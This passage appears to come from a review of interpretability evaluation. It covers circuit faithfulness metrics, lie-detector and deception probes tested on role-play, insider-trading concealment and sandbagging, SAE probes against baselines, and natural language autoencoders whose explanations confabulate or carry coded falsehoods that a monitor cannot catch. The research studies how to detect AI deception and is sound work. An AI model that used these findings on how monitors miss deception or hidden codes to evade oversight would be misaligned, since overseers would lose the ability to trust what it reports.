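Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, compared the two kinds of test directly. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The second layer's attention head does this using the nesting depth that the first layer has computed.

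An attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. Researchers often study a head by reducing these vectors to the few dimensions that account for most of their variation. Friedman and colleagues ran the model with the reduced vectors and counted how often its predictions stayed the same.

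Four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to reach nearly 100% agreement with the original on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A researcher who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

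A different simplification had the opposite fault. When Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its top-scoring position, the simplified model matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting than in training. On that set, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model was slightly more accurate, so it did not reproduce some of the original's mistakes.

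As in the worked example at the start, keeping most of the variance was not enough. The reduced vectors seem to have kept coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones. The coarse features were enough for familiar sequences but not for new ones.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap was widest where the code repeated a name used earlier in the same function. For characters in these repeated names, simplifying one head, which appears to copy earlier text, reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

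Fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might help, but it could still omit a feature that accounts for little of the variation. The evidence comes from small models in which only one component was simplified at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

### How the method of removal changes a circuit's score

Even when researchers test a circuit on held-out behaviour, they have to replace the signals from the rest of the model, and their choice of replacement affects the score.

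*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the best-known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The original study had replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages, and found the circuit recovered 87% of the model's log odds of the right name over the wrong one. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the signals on individual connections outside the circuit, the median recovery rose well above 100%. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages lowered recovery.

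A circuit's score also depends on whether the log odds are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model's log odds are 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the log odds first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit scored substantially higher when they averaged percentages, and that a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model well on average but not on many individual prompts.

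Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement values partly defines the task. Averages preserve whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to select which name. Zeros remove this shared information too, so the circuit also has to determine that a name is needed.

Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer built from a known program to show that the choice of replacement activation can change which connections count as part of a circuit. One connection carried information about each token's position. Replacing its activation with zeros erases this information, so the connection appears necessary, but an activation from another prompt contains the same positions, so the connection appears unnecessary. Three circuit-finding algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model and a similar one because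 researchers had used zeros to define the correct circuit and other prompts to search for it. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

### Choosing between circuits of the same size

A score that depends on the method could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. The score for each circuit S was

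F(S) = −(average KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's)

They compared F with Q(S), the held-out agreement with the model's answers described earlier. In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a range of years, and Q is instead the share of answers in which the second year is later than the first. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher Q has the lower F.

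Geng and colleagues first made candidate circuits by replacing some parts of a known circuit with parts outside it, so that no search algorithm could influence the result. On four tasks in pretrained language models, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of these pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts. The team then ran four circuit-finding algorithms on the same tasks and compared the circuits each one found.

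| Algorithm | Misranked, other prompts | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros | Average loss in Q, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The last column shows the average held-out performance a researcher would lose by trusting F in the misranked pairs. The losses are small when the replacements come from other prompts. Q comes from only 100 prompts, each run with three sets of replacements, so some of these reversals are probably chance. Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits by two other formulas. Across all three kinds of replacement, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.5% of comparisons, and in 0.9% that circuit was worse by at least five points.

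Among the edited circuits for Greater-Than, misranking rose from 4.4% with other prompts to 53.4% with zeros, which is no better than chance. In the misranked pairs, the preferred circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 points. But when the published circuit for indirect object identification was compared with edited versions of it, zeros misranked only 3.9% of pairs, while averages misranked 33.9%.

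However, Q favours scores that replace the signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues always calculated Q that way. The Greater-Than result shows that the choice of replacement affects which circuits score well, but not that using zeros is wrong. By Miller and colleagues' argument, the two replacements may test circuits on different tasks. The reversals are fewer and smaller when F and Q both use other prompts, but those reversals are better evidence against F.

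Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion, in which the components inside a circuit receive altered inputs. One circuit may be less affected by these inputs than another without being a better account of the model. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that F misranked on both sets of prompts, with a difference in Q of at least half a point. They restored some of the intact model's signals on excluded connections in both circuits and recalculated F, trying up to 50 random selections of signals per pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both the search prompts and the held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

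This supports their explanation, but with 50 attempts per pair, some selections might reverse a close ranking whatever caused that ranking. It would help to know how often the same search overturns correct rankings. Restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not compute itself. Geng and colleagues therefore offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not a better score.

The top-ranked explanation can be poor even when the ranking is correct. The published circuit for completing Python documentation gave the model's answer on only 34% of held-out prompts, and none of the four algorithms averaged more than 38% on that task.

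### One circuit for a task, or several

Researchers usually look for a single circuit per task, which assumes that the model handles every example the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that a good score does not support this assumption. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for one circuit on a mixture of two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object a prompt had placed in a given box. Their score is 1 if the circuit matches the full model's preference for the correct answer and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

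| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit did not work on the boxes prompts, nor the boxes circuit on the addition prompts, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks did well on both. About 15% of its connections were shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the boxes circuit and 28% with both. It combined two mechanisms, but this could not be seen from its score.

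This could also happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, counting a failure only when the loss was larger than sampling noise. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

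The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The one-way failures are harder to interpret, since one mechanism may include the other. Each circuit also contained only 5% of the model's connections, so it may have left out some that only a harder variant needs.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns against the opposite error, inferring different mechanisms from circuits that merely look different. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by following "A B C D … A B C" with D. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were in the training data, and tested each circuit on the others' inputs. The circuits were interchangeable, and in every model except the smallest, the connections that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on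 the same kind of token also produced different circuits, which is consistent with the many valid circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted in much smaller networks.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. The tests found the difference in the six transformers that used different components for copying and recall.

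The two sets of results are compatible because Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the problem, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed only how common the tokens were. In both cases, the informative test was to run each circuit on the other's inputs. Comparing lists of connections cannot replace that test.

When scoring a circuit, researchers often keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even though the search selected only some of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which can make a circuit that works poorly look almost complete.

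Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts by which connections matter most for each prompt, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms that still need testing.

### Cues that lie detectors had learned

Safety researchers hope that probes can detect when a model is lying. A probe trained on examples of lies may learn anything that distinguishes those examples from honest ones. A control task would not reveal this, because the activations encode properties such as obedience as well as truth. To rule out obedience, for example, researchers have to test the probe on examples in which obedience doesn't predict whether the model is lying.

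von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used role-play for this. They gave three language models instructions such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and asked questions on which the character contradicts the facts. With 15 characters and about 100 questions for each, they collected 8,916 responses, half in character and half from the ordinary assistant. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the probe has the order backwards.

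In the first test, the true answers came with the assistant's instructions and the false ones with the character's. Most of the earlier probes did well, but they could have done so by detecting the instructions. In the second test, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's instructions, so only the answers differed.

They then built three tests in which a suspected cue points the wrong way:

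- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains examples with wrong answers and a rule that rewards them, so the model finds the false answer more likely than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The instructions describe a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but do not require the character to say so.
- **Compliance.** The model has to answer a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The true answer, (13), breaks the rule and the false one, [11], follows it.

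The table shows the results for five of the eight earlier probes and a new one, on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Role-play, different instructions | Role-play, same instructions | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
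| Stories in which a character has a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two of these probes fell below 0.5 when the instructions were the same. On the compliance test, seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.5, and the eighth scored 0 on persona belief. The probes had apparently learned to treat breaking an instruction as a sign of dishonesty.

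But this cue does not fully explain the role-play failures. The earlier probe that scored worst on compliance (0.03) scored best in role-play with the same instructions (0.90). A model may process obeying a formatting rule differently from staying in character.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple true and false statements, plus questions that the model was told to answer wrongly. The true answer to those questions is unlikely and goes against the instructions, so the probe can't rely on likelihood or obedience to identify it. They acknowledge that its perfect scores on the last three tests are therefore unsurprising. Its success in role-play is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters. On two Gemma models, it was also the only probe to score at least 0.90 on both role-play tests.

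The new probe may still depend on untested cues. On Gemma 4, the probe that uses the reply to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three cue tests but scored 0.17 in role-play with the same instructions, so another cue must have caused its errors.

The results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, because a false statement can harm users whatever the reason for it. If lying requires an intention to deceive, a model playing a flat-earther is not necessarily lying, and a probe that does not flag the role-play might be correct.

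### Probes for particular kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* whether any single probe can detect every kind of deception. They studied probes trained on pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other to be deceptive, each followed by the same factual statement. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. Its input excludes the last five tokens of the statement, so that it learns from the instruction's effect and not from whether the statement turns out to be true.

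They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the scores, while the layer and the choice of facts accounted for less than 3% each. With the usual wording, the average AUROC on ten datasets was 0.689. On one of them, where the model was under pressure to lie about facts it knew, the AUROC was 0.374.

Individual responses suggest why. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, and the user asked whether Boeing had known about faulty software before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the usual probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the usual probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which resembles the compliance cue. The usual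 probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, bluffing and concealment. The single probe that did best on a validation set raised the average AUROC by 0.032, to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, to 0.797. On the dataset about pressure to lie, this second method raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. Its results are optimistic because each probe is chosen using its score on the same data.

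Natarajan and colleagues ran two fairer tests. In the first, the probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. In the second, they generated a new dataset for each of 16 kinds of deception. The probe intended for each kind ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 datasets, compared with about three by chance, and beat the usual probe on 12. Matching the probe to the kind of deception therefore helps, but not reliably, and the auditor has to know which kind to expect.

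The activations seem to contain the information, since probes trained on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine cases out of ten. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to get closer to these scores without training on the kind of deception in the test. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play stories about deception, then tested it on reports that conceal insider trading and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

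They described each activation by its top 100 principal components in the training data, and chose which of these a probe should use in two ways. In the first, they added components one at a time, keeping those that most improved the score on labelled examples of the new deception. In the second, a language model read the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component and judged whether the contrast between them would apply elsewhere. The second method selected 19 components. In both, the probe's weights came only from the role-play stories.

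| Probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row shows that a probe trained only on role-play can detect other kinds of deception if it uses the right components, usually 8 to 15. The language model's selection closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. In a third test, where the model had to confirm or deny the insider trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

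Neither variance nor the probe's own weights identified the components that transferred to held-out behaviour. The components the probe relied on most in training mostly did not transfer, which helps explain why a high training score is a poor guide to held-out performance. The third row is an upper bound rather than a practical method, because an auditor with labelled examples could simply train on them. The study covers only one model and one training dataset.

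### Dictionaries against simple baselines

A probe that uses only a few of an SAE's latents might be less likely to learn accidental cues than one that uses the whole activation, because the latents are supposed to represent concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a headline had made the front page. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The five baseline methods, including logistic regression, used no SAE.

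A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best test result will make SAEs look better than they are. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset, then measured it on separate test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

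SAE probes also did not improve results on average when training examples were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. When some of the training labels were wrong, they did no better than logistic regression. The last test used eight datasets with new kinds of input, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these datasets, although their supposed advantage should have mattered most there.

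Some of the chosen latents were irrelevant. The top eight for detecting the phrase "living room" included one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent that a language model ranked most relevant raised the probe's AUROC on the new inputs by 0.024.

In an informal post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, then lost their advantage once the team found a strong baseline. They also concluded that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to whether an SAE is useful in practice.

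Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes on the whole activation did better than SAE probes. SAEs helped the team quickly find accidental cues in its training data, which it removed before training the linear probes. This made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, but Kantamneni and colleagues had found that simpler methods could reveal such cues too. Partly because of these results, the DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

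Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test whether SAEs find the right concepts. Even with a perfect dictionary, a probe that depends on only a few concepts might not generalise better to new data. Marks thinks a fairer test would have a person read the latents' descriptions and decide which latents the classifier may use.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggests the SAE failed to find the concept. Alternatively, the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working correctly and still be the wrong tool for this task. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it does show that the simpler method was better for building a classifier from labelled examples.

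Steering is a different task, in which the researcher alters activations to make the model write about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebutted this. They used labelled data to select and label the latents, and SAEs then came close to LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning method that the benchmark uses as a reference. This suggests that some of the poor results came from choosing or labelling latents incorrectly, not from a lack of useful directions in the dictionary. However, this method gives up one attraction of SAEs, which was that they could find concepts without labelled data.

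Mueller and colleagues compared SAEs with other ways of locating a variable, such as the answer to an intermediate step, inside a model. On their benchmark, SAE latents did no better than the model's own neurons, which need no extra training. DAS, which learns from labelled examples, did best, though it has the faults described in the previous section.

These results concern tasks where the researcher already knows the concept. Marks and the DeepMind team agree that SAEs may still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, a use that tests with fixed labels do not measure. A good probing score also does not make a dictionary safe for editing a model, as Chanin's shuffled SAE showed.

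### Behaviour that no test includes

A held-out test can reveal a disagreement only on the inputs it contains. If a model behaves badly on one prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a case, and the auditor would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance. If the behaviour depends on something that never occurs in the population the auditor samples from, a sample of any size will miss it.

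Tests on new kinds of input avoid some of this problem because the researcher deliberately includes unusual cases, but someone has to think of those cases. Friedman and colleagues' second simplification would have passed every test without the bracket sequences with deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues point to the same difficulty in neuroscience. Early research on the retina used simple images such as bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so no number of these experiments could have revealed what those cells do.

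## Text explanations of activations checked claim by claim

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) outputs sentences, whereas a probe outputs a number and a dictionary outputs a list of latents. Many of these sentences describe the text the model was processing, so anyone who has that text can check them one at a time. Researchers did this several times in 2026 and found that NLAs with good reconstruction scores produce many false claims.

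### How an NLA learns to write

An NLA has two parts, a verbaliser that writes a few short paragraphs about an activation and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from those paragraphs. Both start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried training them on reconstruction alone, and some runs ended in garbled text even though variance explained was rising.

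They therefore added a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to list the features a model would most need to predict what comes next. The last item had to describe the end of the passage. They then trained the verbaliser to write such a list from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. Claude was given only the passage, not the activation, so its lists are guesses about what the activation contains. After the warm start, an NLA typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

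Next, during reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes several texts for each activation, and texts with smaller squared reconstruction errors earn higher rewards. Training makes the higher-reward texts more likely and also fits the reconstructor to the new texts. To keep the text readable, training penalises the KL divergence between the verbaliser's current word probabilities and those it had after the warm start.

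The reward calculation does not use the passage itself, so a false claim lowers the reward only if it makes the reconstruction worse. If the reconstructor ignores the claim, the reward does not change. The claim can even raise the reward if the reconstructor has learned which passages tend to produce it.

### How many claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a small model split the explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into claims and compare each with the passage. The passage supported 64% of claims about its general theme, 28% of those that named an entity, such as a person, and 24% of those that gave a specific detail, such as a quotation. Most false claims were related to the subject. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, the NLA might name a king whom the passage never mentions.

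Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two signs that a claim is true. True claims were more likely to recur in the NLA's explanations of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The second sign was too noisy to judge individual claims by. They therefore advise reading explanations for recurring themes and giving little weight to single details. This is sensible, but it means an auditor who needs a detail, such as the exact phrase that triggers a behaviour, can't rely on the NLA for it.

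*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the usefulness and truth of explanations separately. One judge model saw only the explanation and had to answer questions about the passage, such as its topic or tense, and pick its real continuation from ten candidates. A second judge compared the explanation's claims with the passage. Across four NLAs released by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the first judge answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly and picked the right continuation at least 96% of the time, but the second judge found that 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the passage.

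One example helps explain how a mostly false explanation can be so informative. A passage gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis and added two more fabrications. A reader would get the name wrong but would learn that the passage was about somebody's real name, which is enough to answer many questions about it.

Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs for three models and found that usefulness and confabulation rose together. They measured usefulness with pairs of similar passages that give different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". For each passage, they compared the probability the judge assigned to the right answer when it read that passage's explanation with the probability it assigned when it read the other passage's explanation. The gap was 0.6 to 1.1 nats after the warm start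 and grew to 1.2 to 2.4 nats within a few hundred training steps. Over all of training, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with variance explained (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96).

The gain in usefulness is smaller than that gap suggests, because most of the gap came from the other passage's explanation misleading the judge more. Compared with no explanation, the right one helped the judge by 0.19 to 0.29 nats after the warm start and by 0.31 to 0.49 nats later in training.

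Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so the increase may depend on the model or the judge. Neither team found that more training made the claims more accurate. An informal forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, describes a similar result for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning raised variance explained from 0.185 to 0.413, but a model judge rated about 90% of the specific claims unsupported.

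### An NLA that started from false statements

Zhang and Turner (2026) tested whether good reconstruction requires true statements. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One had the normal warm start. For the other, they told Claude to replace each item on its list with a false statement related to the passage. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* summarises the results, using "plausible" for claims that a model judge found true of the passage.

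| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct almost equally well, although one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. The proposition about tied scores implies that an auditor who sees a variance explained of about 0.7 can't tell which kind of NLA produced an explanation. Reinforcement learning also made plausible claims rarer in the normal NLA.

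Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The first is that a few true statements account for most of the score, especially those about the final token. Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, even when told to make everything false. Earlier work had found that removing the paragraph about the last token ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs hardly affects it. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA to write only that last paragraph, it still reached 0.67. The rest of the text can then contain almost any claims without much effect on the score.

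The other explanation is that the false statements carry information because they depend on the passage. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. If similar passages lead to similar falsehoods, the reconstructor can learn to treat "Portuguese fishing villages" as a code for Latin American crafts.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found evidence for both. Dingeto replaced claims with false alternatives and measured how far the reconstruction score fell, to test whether the reconstruction depended on them. In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference, which fits the idea that the reconstructor ignores most details. The true share is probably higher, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only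 28% of the time.

Codes appeared in Dingeto's small artificial settings, where every fact in the text was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor trained separately from that verbaliser, the share of these coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The code was specific to the original NLA's verbaliser and reconstructor, which had been trained together.

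Released NLAs show little sign of codes that depend on particular words. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reordered the points in explanations, paraphrased them and translated them into French, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. But these tests can't rule out codes that depend on meaning, because a false statement keeps its meaning when it is reordered, paraphrased or translated.

Training removes some useless text. Zhang and Turner added a sentence to all of Claude's lists saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbaliser stopped writing it within the first 100 of about 780 reinforcement learning steps. The sentence was the same for every passage, so it used up limited space without helping the reconstructor. Training does not put the same pressure on falsehoods that vary with the passage.

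These experiments used one small, fairly old model, a small training set and a model as the judge. The normal NLA was also far less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models. The comparison between the two warm starts is more reliable, because the same model judged both NLAs.

### True statements that earn no reward

The reward can also overlook true and informative statements. Lek and colleagues proved this for the usual setting, in which both the original and the rebuilt activation have length 1. Many different activations could lead the verbaliser to write the same text. Let H be one of them at random, let μ be their average, and let u be the reconstructor's answer. Since H and u have length 1,

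average of ‖H − u‖² = 1 + 1 − 2(u · μ)

This is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ, which gives

lowest average error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The best possible score therefore depends on the text only through the average of the activations it could describe. A statement that rules out half of those activations does not raise that score if the average stays the same.

In Lek and colleagues' example, an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The last row of the table is an added comparison.

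| Text | Remaining directions | Length of their average | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | All four | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right and left | 0 | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right and up | 0.71 | 0.59 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out two of the four directions, so they are equally informative. But right and left cancel out, so a verbaliser that correctly writes "horizontal" does no better than one that writes nothing.

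In Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' alternative, the reconstructor receives the text and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate has moved it to (0.55, 0.5). Without the text, right and up are both likely directions, and the best guess is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. If the text is "horizontal", up is ruled out, so the best guess becomes about (0.91, 0) and the squared error falls to 0.008.

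The new reward adds up the errors over many noise levels. In the example, the explanation "horizontal" scores about 0.69 nats higher than an empty one. That is log 2, the information gained by narrowing four equally likely options to two.

The table compares the two methods on the three models and includes the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for two of those models. "Questions" refers to the questions about the passage, and "behaviour" measures how well one can predict from the explanation whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

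| Model | NLA | Questions | Behaviour | Claims without support | Writing defects per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 79.4% | 82.7 | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Retrained | 79.7% | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 84.7% | 83.4 | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Retrained | 84.2% | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
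| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Retrained | 77.5% | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's share of unsupported claims was 8 to 17 percentage points lower than that of the retrained NLAs. It was about as useful as they were, although it predicted behaviour slightly worse for two of the models. The passages still did not support most of its claims.

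The proof only partly explains this improvement, because it shows why some true statements go unrewarded but not why false ones become more common. Flow-NLA's reward doesn't check the passage either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still favour false wording. They also caution that they can't credit the whole improvement to the new reward, because they ran the models differently.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

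In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) draw a philosophical distinction between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. A successful reconstruction shows that the text has enough information to identify the activation, but the text may still describe it wrongly, much as a wrong name can identify the right person if everyone uses it.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measured the difference in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human monitor. Given two explanations of an activation, the reconstructor selected the one whose rebuilt activation was closer in direction to the real one. This favours the NLA, because a human monitor can't compare an explanation with the activation.

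The first test compared the NLA's explanation of a conversation with its explanations of eight other conversations. Over 40 conversations, the right explanation won all 320 comparisons. In the next test, the alternatives were copies of the right explanation with one claim changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is consistent with both guessing and a modest ability to detect false claims.

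The size of the changes in error explains the low score. The reconstructor's output was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Making one claim false increased this error by only 0.06 degrees on average, while using another conversation's explanation increased it by about 24 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as the false claim did.

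The paper acknowledges that its experiment assumes the NLA's original explanation is true. This weakness could also push the score towards 50%. Lek and colleagues found no support for 93% of the claims in explanations from a released NLA for the same model, so many of the changes may have replaced one false claim with another, and no monitor could reliably choose between those. A fairer test would change only claims that the conversation supports.

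The paper proposes adding such comparisons to training and rewarding the verbaliser when its text helps to distinguish a true account from a similar false one. This would supply the missing incentive. However, someone has to know which account is true, so for now the method is mostly limited to claims about the conversation, and a monitor could check those by reading the conversation itself.

### Training the model to keep facts readable

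Changing an NLA's training can't recover a fact that the activation doesn't contain. Dingeto found that probes on the Qwen model recovered specific facts with about a third of the accuracy they had for the general subject, so many of the missing details may not have been in the activation. Rewarding the verbaliser for claims that affect the reconstruction raised the reward, but an independent check found no increase in the share of such claims.

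Dingeto's remedy, decodability supervision, changes the model itself. The developer chooses some facts in advance and attaches small linear classifiers that predict them from a hidden layer. Training then minimises

language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

where w sets how much weight the classifiers get. The model learns to keep the chosen facts where a simple probe can read them.

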